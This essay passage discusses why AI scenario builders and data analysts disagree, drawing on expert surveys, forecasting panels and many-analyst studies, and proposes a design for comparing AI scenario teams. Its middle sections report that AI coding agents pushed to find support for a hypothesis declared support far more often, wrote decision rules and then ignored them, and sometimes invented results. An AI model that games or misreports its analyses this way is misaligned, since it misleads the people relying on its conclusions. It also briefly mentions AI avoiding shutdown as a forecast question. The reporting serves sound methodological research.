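| CFG | Five futures that vary in the speed of progress and in how many actors lead it | Not given | Ten endings, two for each future | A separate list for Europe |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Not given | What AI systems can do by 2030 | Outside its subject |
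| GO-Science | Five futures, from slower progress to take-off | Not given | Effects on jobs, security and relations between states | Left to officials |

Most of the table can't be used to measure agreement. Three of the four builders gave no likelihoods. The outcomes cover different subjects, since one set describes what AI can do and another describes its effects on jobs. Only CFG turned its scenarios into a list of policies.

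The events are easier to compare, at least for the pace of progress. All four works include a future in which progress speeds up sharply. The OECD and British sets differ on the possibility of a stall, and CFG is closer to the OECD set. In CFG's first future, "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds AI back starting in 2026. A team starting work today would be unlikely to choose that date.

Even this comparison depends on how the reader classifies CFG's plateau. If each set of scenarios is treated as a list of the paces it includes, a reader who counts the plateau as a stall will find that CFG and GO-Science share one pace out of four, a Jaccard index of 0.25. A reader who counts it as a slowdown will find two shared paces out of three, an index of 0.67, and could fairly describe the two organisations as mostly agreeing.

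CFG's advice also overlaps with what RAND's players wanted. Its *AI Preparedness Robust Policy Options for Europe* proposes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It also recommends some measures with no obvious counterpart in the games, such as a unified European capital market and special zones for building data centres. People who start from Europe's long-term position would be more likely to think of investment than players with two hours to stop a cyberattack, so the form of the exercise may matter as much as the people in it.

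Builders can use likelihood in their advice without giving exact probabilities, as the Canadian think tank CIGI does in *AI National Security Scenarios*. CIGI based its scenarios on a one-day exercise that it held with the Canadian government in 2025. It says the most challenging ones are becoming more plausible and, partly for that reason, urges governments to act on them immediately. GO-Science does neither. An official could find similar futures in the two sets but come away from CIGI's with a much greater sense of urgency.

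### Builders who read each other's drafts

Agreement among these works is not independent confirmation. Several people who wrote the other sets commented on CFG's drafts. Daan Juijn, one of CFG's scenario authors, and Matt Chessen, who co-wrote two of RAND's reports on its games, both reviewed *AI 2027*. RAND and CFG also produced a joint report about AGI and Europe (2025).

Earlier scenarios also influenced later ones. CFG credits Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with early cues about what to track, such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations. If CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* both emphasise computing power, their agreement therefore counts as roughly one opinion, perhaps a well-founded one, rather than two.

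None of this is improper, and most authors should welcome comments from people who know the subject. But because these works share advisers, their disagreements are more informative than their agreements. CFG was written with a good knowledge of the case for a rapid take-off but still describes a future in which progress plateaus, a choice that shared advisers can't explain.

### Many builders, one required ending

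In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest that gave many teams the same rules. Each team had to describe a plausible world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI, in which things had gone well.

That last rule makes the contest almost useless for measuring agreement about risk. All the teams agreed on a good outcome because the rule required it, and a team that thought catastrophe much more likely could still enter. The entries can only show how many different routes to a good future the teams could imagine. Even that range may be skewed, because competing for prizes gave the teams a reason to be original that a team advising a government would not have.

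The contest is more encouraging as a practical model, because many teams were willing to write detailed AI scenarios to a common brief. If the organisers had instead asked for the most likely course of events and kept the teams from seeing one another's work, they would have run most of the missing experiment. They would also have needed to give every team the same evidence and have several readers compare the results.

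### Researchers who rated the same scenarios

People who only rate a scenario make far fewer choices than the person who builds it, so raters should agree more. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tested this in 2020 by sending the same five scenarios to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The scenarios included a superintelligent system taking control, war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate how likely each scenario was to be the cause.

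The median answers for all five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. If each person's answers added up to no more than 100%, nobody could have done this for two scenarios, so at least five people must each have thought a different scenario was the main danger. The medians alone don't show this disagreement, and could suggest that experts regard the five routes as about equally likely.

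Five of 75 respondents is a small share, so a government that picked one respondent at random would probably not have picked one of the five. The highest answer in a survey also usually rises with the number of respondents. Still, a scenario builder who gives misuse a 70% chance has little reason to write about anything else, and one who gives superintelligence the same chance would write about that instead. Both could have read the same papers, and neither would have made an obvious mistake.

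The survey is six years old and predates ChatGPT, and there seems to be no newer one that asks researchers for the same kind of probabilities. The closest is a much larger survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, but it asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, and someone can think a scenario deserves extreme concern while also thinking it unlikely. Researchers have learned a great deal about AI since 2020, and repeating the survey could show within a few weeks whether they now agree more about which route leads to catastrophe.

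## Why analysts differ, and what makes them differ less

Scenario builders with the same brief might disagree because they already held different beliefs, because they had to choose between options without much reason to prefer one, or because the evidence does not settle the question. In the invented case, Team A chose the difficulty of alignment as a driving force and Team B chose the spread of open-weight models. Team A's members may already have feared losing control of AI, or they may have needed a third factor and used the one somebody suggested. Or perhaps both teams were guessing, because nobody can know yet which factor will matter more by 2032.

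Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The government could offset analysts' beliefs by hiring teams that are known to disagree. It could reduce arbitrary choices by writing a more precise brief, or average them out by hiring more teams. If the knowledge doesn't exist, the government can only pay for research or prepare for more than one answer. In that case, a more precise brief could do harm by making a guess look like a fact.

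### Views on immigration

Social scientists still disagree about how much researchers' beliefs affect their findings, even in the study with some of the best data on the question. Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and found that the researchers' characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the work of 71 of those teams and reached a different conclusion.

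Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams tended to report more positive effects of immigration on support for social policy than anti-immigration teams did. The gap was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

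Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants in a country or only each year's net arrivals. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

The original analysis could have missed such an effect because it held the teams' methods constant. Suppose Method 1 always gives +2 and Method 2 always gives −2. Teams that favour immigration use Method 1 three times out of four, and teams that oppose it use Method 2 three times out of four. Teams in favour then average +1 and teams against average −1. But an analyst who compares only teams that used the same method will find no difference between the two groups, because everyone who used Method 1 got +2 and everyone who used Method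 2 got −2.

Beliefs can also shift the average estimate without explaining much of the spread. The regression behind Borjas and Breznau's main comparison explained only about 7% of the variation in estimates, even with discipline, skill and experience included, so someone who knew a team's politics would still have been bad at guessing its estimate.

The effect itself is also in doubt. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that it depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines. Four teams were each alone in a category, so adjusting for discipline removed their influence on the estimated effect of beliefs. Those teams' results contradicted the hypothesis, and once they could influence the estimate, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration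 research*, a commentary on the dispute, the critics tried 84 models and found a significant link only in the preferred model and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was any coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had already tried 883 models and found a link in 88% of them, using a looser threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl checked the same claim against the same data and found support in 4% of their models.

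The critics have the stronger case at present, because a result that depends on how four of the 71 teams are treated is weak evidence. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the study can't settle the question.

### People worried and unworried about AI

Informed people hold different beliefs about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

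Respondents who knew more about AI safety were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Another possible explanation is that people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

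Familiarity with the survey's terms also explains little. One term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

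Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed anyone's beliefs. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued to the final part of the survey, so this was a weak test of whether arguments can persuade experts.

The respondents agreed more about what to do than about the danger. 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

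*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer attempt to resolve the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

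The participants had to estimate the chance that by 2100 AI will cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
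|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's estimate fell. Argument was only part of the reason. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

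Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement that remained. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

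The two groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human performance in most economically important areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

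These answers came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Nobody in 2023 had evidence that could show which starting point fits AI better, so people relied on their general picture of the world.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers ignorance a bigger source of uncertainty about AI risk than randomness. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and that could have stars on three others. 1/6 is a reasonable answer to how confident you should be that a star will come up, because it counts only the known star, and 4/6 is a reasonable answer to how possible a star is, because it also counts the sides that could have one. Two analysts who gave these answers could talk for weeks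 without either finding a mistake, but they could settle the matter by looking at the other sides.

The groups might still have agreed on some policies. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". Other participants may not have shared this view. The researchers deliberately recruited people with strongly opposed views, so we can infer little from the gap about how far apart two ordinary scenario teams would be. Both groups have had more than three years of new evidence since then.

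Later results suggest that specialists also disagree among themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel, launched in 2025, that tracks forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In early answers, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

### Giving AI analysts a point of view

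Surveys can't show that beliefs cause analysts to reach different conclusions, because people with different beliefs also differ in their training, jobs and friends. AI analysts allow a cleaner test, since researchers can give the same model different instructions and change nothing else.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models analyze three datasets, testing a different hypothesis on each. The datasets were the football data used by Silberzahn and colleagues, data from a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and surveys of American voters and their television habits. Some instructions were neutral, some called the hypothesis implausible or plausible, and others told the model to look for support for it. The strongest version encouraged the model to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis.

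Across 4,946 runs, the models' verdicts depended heavily on these instructions. The share of runs with a verdict that the hypothesis was supported rose by 34 percentage points on the voter data and 66 on the programming data between the most sceptical version and the one that pushed hardest for support. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

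An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction but only 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between the verdicts but did not remove them. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make itself.

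Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran a similar experiment on the immigration data with two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. When the researchers said they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the agents' average estimates hardly changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex in four, up from three. Both increases could easily be due to chance.

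Both experiments suggest that pressure to find support matters more than a stated belief. But an AI system that has just read one sentence about its opinions is not much like a person who has held them for 20 years and may look for support without being told to. The experiments are better evidence about what happens when a client makes the desired answer clear, as a government might if it asked Team A for "the case for inspectors".

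Analysts can also differ when nobody gives them an opinion. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each combination of model, instructions and settings ten times, for 480 attempts in all. Even runs with identical settings could give different estimates, mainly because the models prepared the data differently, for example by sorting the records in different orders or treating missing names differently. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few might have led a reader to report one. This variation can arise without any belief about New Brunswick, and averaging several runs would be a sensible way to reduce it.

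### Why the verdict is the weak point

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to explore several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then found in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates barely changed. Codex went only from three to five, so the instruction does not affect every AI analyst equally.

Claude Code could do this because it had many estimates to choose from. A normal run produced about 53, of which roughly ten were significant in the direction of the hypothesis and two in the opposite direction. The rest were inconclusive. An analyst can describe those results honestly as "mostly no effect", or can cite the ten and call the hypothesis supported, without changing the code or the estimates.

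Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under normal instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as four significant results out of six. When it was told to find support, only eight plans included one.

Judging by their own counts, however, a written rule seems to offer little protection. Under normal instructions, Claude Code declared support in none of the 11 runs with a rule. When told to find support, it declared it in at least six of the eight runs with a rule. Only two of the 20 conclusions written under that instruction quoted a rule from the plan. Claude Code seems to have written rules and then ignored or loosened them, so a rule probably helps only if someone else applies it.

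This problem is worse for recommendations drawn from scenarios. The notes from 20 games contain hundreds of remarks, and a reader who already favours inspectors will find players who asked for them. A written scenario often has no estimates, so readers have no numbers to check the recommendation against. Teams also don't usually say in advance which events would lead to which advice. Two readers could therefore agree on everything that happened in Team A's scenario and still each recommend what their own clients had hoped for.

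One way to check whether a verdict depends on the evidence is to remove the evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It answered 100 times with the real data and 100 times after they had shuffled every column, which destroyed any relationship in the data. A trustworthy "yes" should disappear when the data are shuffled.

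Codex passed both tests on five datasets. On five others its average answer was "no", although a single run could still have produced a "yes". On the remaining dataset it leaned towards "yes", but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave for shuffled data. Its stated confidence poorly predicted how stable its answers were.

A government could try the same thing with scenario teams by giving one team the usual evidence and a similar team a version in which alignment research had gone much better. If both teams still wrote that AI agents escape human control and recommended inspectors, the recommendation probably came from the teams' beliefs rather than the evidence.

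### Tighter instructions

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) tested whether more precise instructions make human analysts agree. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the effect of the same policy three times. They had a lot of freedom the first time, had to use a shared research design the second time, and the third time also received data the organisers had already cleaned.

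| Instructions | Range covering the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|
| Few constraints | 3.1 percentage points |
| Shared research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| Shared design and cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

The shared design did not reduce the spread of estimates, partly because teams did not follow it exactly. The cleaned data helped, but by the third round the spread was only about a quarter smaller than at the start, even though almost all the teams were analysing the same number of people. Practice may account for some of that reduction, because every team did the rounds in the same order.

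More precise instructions therefore helped only when they covered the choices that mattered. Data cleaning mattered more than research design, though most people would have guessed the opposite. Data preparation also caused much of the variation in the AI runs on New Brunswick's appointments.

Instructions can make analysts' results differ less if they are detailed enough. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's original result. The test covered only one specification, and although it shows that others can repeat a method, it doesn't show that the method was right.

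In scenario work, cleaning the data would mean turning the folder of evidence into a common set of starting facts. The government could tell both teams what AI systems can do today, which incidents count as serious and how many deaths count as a catastrophe. That would probably remove some of the accidental differences between Team A and Team B. The teams would still have to judge for themselves whether oversight will keep up with progress.

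### Feedback and discussion

Researchers know less about whether feedback helps. The football teams read one another's comments, and their final estimates still varied widely. But the study had no comparison group without feedback, so the estimates might otherwise have varied even more.

Reviewers may also encourage analysts to be conventional. In the immigration study, four or five other participants rated a description of each model without seeing its results. Borjas and Breznau report that moderate teams received higher average ratings than teams with strong views on either side. This could be because strong views lead to worse methods, or equally because reviewers prefer familiar methods. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unusual model might be closer to the truth.

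Structured discussion did little to narrow the gap between the worried and sceptical forecasters, although it helped them find where they disagreed. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only in response to important new information. It is reasonable for one person to treat a peer's change of mind as evidence, but if everyone in a group does so, they might all converge on a single mistake.

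Suppose ten analysts estimate a risk, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 3 points (10/√10). If they instead meet first and all adopt the most senior member's estimate, they agree perfectly, but the average has a typical error of 10 points. An official who judged the estimates by how closely they agreed would prefer the second set, even though its typical error is about three times as large.

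A shared template can have the same effect. In the ammonia study, the teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe came much closer together after the organisers told them all to assume a length of 10 metres. If the real pipe had been 100 metres long, any team that multiplied length by a failure rate would have been wrong by a factor of ten, and the teams' agreement would not have revealed the error. Their original disagreement about the length would at least have prompted someone to measure the pipe.

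## How AI scenario studies could report differences between analysts

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) recommends ten practices, developed with a panel of 50 experts on research methods. Organisers should justify how many analysts they recruit, and give them all the same data and question without revealing which method or answer they expect. Teams should not discuss their work with each other until every team has submitted its first report. Each team should then submit its code, results and conclusion, and explain how the conclusion follows from the results. The organisers should publish all of this, and report how many teams withdrew and why.

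Most of these practices would work for written scenarios too. The explanation would be especially useful, because Team A would have to say why a story about escaped AI agents calls for inspectors rather than something else. The code has no equivalent, because nobody can rerun a story. The nearest substitute is a log of which options the analysts rejected and why, which Aczel and colleagues suggest as an optional extra. Without code, scenario builders need this log more than data analysts do.

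One of the oldest examples in the guidance compared texts rather than numbers. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to translate an Assyrian inscription independently, to check that people had really deciphered the language. Their translations matched closely, which was strong evidence that they had, because an inscription has a correct meaning. Ten scenarios of 2032 could match because their builders had the same advisers, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. But the example does show that organisers can compare prose if every team works from the same source.

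### Publishing the alternatives

A single team can also show how much its own choices affect its results. In a multiverse analysis, the team lists the defensible options at each step, runs the combinations and publishes all the results. A specification curve charts the estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath showing which options produced each one.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents to build such a curve for the data on immigration and social policy. It contains 4,392 analyses in which an AI reviewer had found no major errors. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The grid shows that analyses using the total number of immigrants in a country leaned strongly towards negative estimates, while those using new arrivals leaned towards positive ones.

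They also propose that authors report an "m-value", which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone could have chosen:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that low. A small m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong, because the team might have used a good method that the agents rarely tried. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the agents and their instructions.

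Scenario builders can compare the advice that follows from different choices, even though a scenario produces no estimate to plot on a curve. Suppose Team A identifies three choices it could have made differently: whether economic damage counts as a catastrophe, whether the client is the US government or a European one, and whether AI progress can slow down. That gives 2³ = 8 versions. Eight full scenarios would be too much work, but the team could write half a page on each version and record what it would recommend first. If it recommended inspectors first in all four American versions and none of the European ones, an official would know that the advice depends on the client and not on the definition of catastrophe.

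### Finding the choices

A team can only vary the choices it has noticed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to find choices in finished analyses, and applies it to 223 analyses of the football data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. The tool classed two options as rivals, and placed them at the same "fork", if one competent analyst could not do both in the same analysis.

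The study found 317 forks, but only 17 were both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and contested (analysts who reached them chose differently). The total is unreliable, since repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. The forks reached most often were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached came up again when the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch. If other scenarios show a similar pattern, organisers could publish a short list of contested choices and leave out hundreds of minor ones.

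Given only the written reports, however, the tool could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. A published scenario is all prose, so its readers may miss many of the builders' choices, particularly the futures they considered and dropped. These percentages come from one study of statistical work, and the share for scenarios could differ. Builders should write down their choices as they make them, because readers and tools can't reliably reconstruct them later.

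### A design for AI scenarios

The following design is an original proposal, and nobody has tested it. It adapts the practices above to the government in the invented case.

The government writes three briefs, on subjects as varied as the ones it usually asks about, because with only one, it couldn't tell whether teams differ in general or only on that question. It lists the teams that could do the work, draws twelve at random, and asks each to name its regular advisers and the published scenarios it has read. Every team then restates the question in its own words. If Team B plans to count economic damage as a catastrophe and Team A doesn't, the government can settle the definition before the teams start work.

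The teams then work without seeing one another's drafts. If one asks for clarification, everyone gets the answer. Each may write its scenario however it likes, but it must also fill in the same short form:

- up to five key events, in order and with dates
- the probability of a catastrophe by 2032, with a range
- the most likely outcome if there is one
- the first thing the government should do, and what would change that advice

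After a team submits its form, it receives a list of every measure that any team recommended and says which ones it would support. Seeing the list earlier would give teams ideas for their own recommendations.

Three readers then classify all the reports without knowing which team wrote each one, and the government publishes how often the readers agreed. Fröhling and colleagues similarly hid from their raters whether a person or an AI had thought of each risk.

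Finally, the teams discuss the results and answer the same questions again. The closest precedent for this step comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 teams to project the effects of four workplace reopening policies in an American county of 100,000 people. After the first round, everyone saw all the results, labelled with letters instead of team names, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. The teams then submitted new projections.

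The discussion cleared up misunderstandings but didn't resolve real disagreements. In the first round, teams gave different answers for how many days workplaces would be closed under a policy of keeping them closed throughout, because some counted from the stay-at-home order and others from the start of the forecast. In the second round they all gave the same number, but their projections of infections still varied widely.

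Most of the models nevertheless ranked the policies in the same order, which Shea and colleagues had not expected. That agreement is useful to anyone who needs advice more than numbers. The four policies ran from strict to loose, though, and most models of an infectious disease will predict more infections when more people go to work. The agreement may not carry over to AI, because measures such as inspectors and backup payment systems have no such natural order.

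### A reporting table

Suppose the government has followed this design for the 2032 brief. Twelve teams started and ten finished. The results in the table are invented.

| Question | First answers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Main route to catastrophe | Loss of control 7, criminal misuse 3 | Loss of control 6, criminal misuse 4 |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2032 | Median 4%, range 0.5% to 30% | Median 5%, range 1% to 25% |
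| Most likely outcome | Mass deaths 7, financial collapse 3 | Mass deaths 7, financial collapse 3 |
| First recommendation | Inspectors 6, backup payment systems 3, state-funded AI developer 1 | Inspectors 5, backup payment systems 4, state-funded AI developer 1 |
| Supports reporting serious AI incidents within a day | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Supports backup payment systems | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
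| Supports inspectors | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Supports a state-funded AI developer | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Reports that all three readers classified alike | 9 of 10 | Not repeated |

An official who had hired only one of these ten teams would most likely have been advised to make inspectors the top priority. But three of the teams oppose inspectors, so the official could easily have been advised against them. Incident reporting is the only measure that all ten teams support, though none ranked it first.

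Unanimous support may only mean that a measure is cheap and hard to object to. The government should also ask the teams how much each measure would reduce the risk. If all ten teams think that incident reporting would barely help, their support for it is a weak reason to adopt it.

An official who needs one ordered list could ask each team to rank the measures and then combine the rankings. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* does this for disease outbreaks with voting rules, which don't assume that different models' numbers are comparable. In its two examples, every rule chose the same interventions as a ranking by average projection. Adding noisy models made little difference, but adding biased ones affected how robust the ranking was. A government that hired four teams with the same outlook could distort its list in the same way, so it should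 publish the separate rankings next to the combined one.

### What a small number of teams can show

Ten teams are a sample of all the teams that the government might have hired. If a share *d* of that wider pool would dissent from a recommendation, the chance that *k* randomly drawn teams include no dissenter is (1 − *d*)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share of dissenters that is still compatible with unanimity at 95% confidence:

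d = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Teams drawn, all in agreement | Share of the wider pool that could still dissent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Agreement among three teams is therefore weak evidence of agreement across the pool. If three different recommendations were equally common in the pool, three teams would still have a one-in-nine chance of all giving the same one. The government would need 29 teams in complete agreement to bring the possible share of dissenters below 10%.

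In the invented results, up to 26% of the pool could oppose incident reporting. The same method gives 39% for backup payment systems, which one of the ten teams opposed, and 61% for inspectors, which three opposed. So although the teams supported inspectors seven to three, the government can't be confident that most of the pool would. If the two teams that withdrew had both opposed incident reporting, the possible share of dissenters would rise from 26% to 44%, which is a good reason to publish why they left.

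These figures come from the teams' first answers, because teams that have talked to each other are no longer independent. They also assume that the teams were drawn at random. If the government had invited ten teams it already knew, it would have learned little about the others.

Revealing disagreement takes far fewer teams than establishing agreement. Aczel and colleagues describe two papers that used the same surgical records to test whether removing an appendix in a bag prevents infections. One found that it does and the other that it doesn't, which was enough to show that the answer depended on the analysis. For the same reason, according to the guidance, one extra analyst or a handful is enough for many projects meant only to check a conclusion. If a pool of teams were split in the same proportions as the ten in the table (six, three and one), two teams from it would have a 54% chance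 of giving different first recommendations. If only 10% of the pool dissented, that chance would be 18%, and the government would probably miss the disagreement.

### AI models as extra teams

An AI model could write a scenario for far less than a human team would charge. In Miao and colleagues' study, each AI analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A long scenario would cost more, but a government could still afford hundreds.

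Many runs of one model are not many teams, however. Suppose the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*. For the purpose of averaging, *k* runs are then worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, 100 runs are worth about two. An official who entered 100 unanimous runs into the formula for dissent would get 3%, and might conclude that almost no human team would disagree.

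Using several models helps less than one might hope. Fröhling and colleagues tried two from OpenAI and one from Meta, and all three wrote mostly about social consequences and almost never about the environment. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots because of their training data. In their pilot runs, some agents recalled published findings about the football data instead of analysing it. An AI scenario team might similarly reproduce the plot of *AI 2027* and present it as its own reasoning.

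Researchers can make a model's runs differ by giving it opposing beliefs, but the resulting disagreement can be smaller than human disagreement on one measure and much larger on another. Miao and colleagues told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with those views, but the gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large as the human one. The human gap is also an uncertain standard, since critics of Borjas and Breznau dispute that political views affected those teams' results at all.

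AI runs are better suited to tests that benefit from using the same analyst each time. A government could give one model the 2032 brief 20 times with "catastrophe" defined by deaths alone and 20 times with economic damage included. If the advice changed, the government would know to settle the definition before paying any human teams. It could also repeat one version to measure how much a single analyst varies, or remove a report from the folder of evidence to see whether the advice changes. Ross and Ross' simulated panel lets a human expert overrule it at any stage, which would allow a similar test of one judgement at a time.

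Anyone who publishes AI-written scenarios should report the AI results separately from those of human teams. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their exact prompts just as they disclose code and data. Scenario publishers should also report the model, its version and settings, whether it could search the web, how many runs they made, and how many they discarded and why. Balaji and colleagues found that a model's name can start to refer to a newer version without notice, so they recorded which version answered each request.

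### What a single team can do

Individual teams, each with one budget, will probably keep producing most AI scenarios, but a team can still give readers some idea of what another might have concluded.

A scenario study can start by naming the choices that would reverse its main recommendation. Team A might write that it would put backup payment systems first if it thought the chance of losing control of AI was below 1%, or if its client could not regulate the leading companies. Readers are unlikely to identify these choices alone. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed human-made data analyses, described as AI-generated, to 48 people with some statistical training and asked what they would try next. Only six suggested a specific alternative model or a specific factor to adjust for.

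The team can also ask an outsider to redo one step without seeing the original result. The choice of driving forces suits this test because it takes about a day and shapes everything after it. CFG cut 25 factors to nine. If an outsider chose nine from the same list at random, about three would match CFG's on average (9 × 9/25 = 3.24). Eight matches would suggest that the list and the stated criteria largely determined the choice, while four would suggest that it depended mostly on who was choosing, in which case the team should tell its readers.

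Scenario studies should report disagreement within the team next to the main conclusion. One sentence on the first page of *AI 2027* would have been enough to mention FutureSearch's much slower forecast. Dissenters should write that sentence themselves, because the majority has little reason to argue well against its own view.

### Cost, false precision and convenient answers

A government may not have the money or time to commission ten full scenarios. The forms matter more than the stories for this purpose, so it could commission one full scenario and ask the other nine teams for only a form and two pages of reasoning. It could also start with two teams and pay for more only if they disagree. That would often miss a minority view, but it would detect many cases where analysts are evenly split. Ten short reports are a minor expense for a decision that costs billions, such as building a national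 AI developer, but they probably aren't worth it for a discussion paper.

A harder problem is false precision, because a table of numbers can make guesses look like measurements. For example, "70% of experts support inspectors" sounds like a finding about experts in general, when it means that seven of the ten teams said yes. The table also does not show which teams are right. The government should report counts instead of percentages and give the range of probabilities with any average. It should not calculate a reliability coefficient from a single brief.

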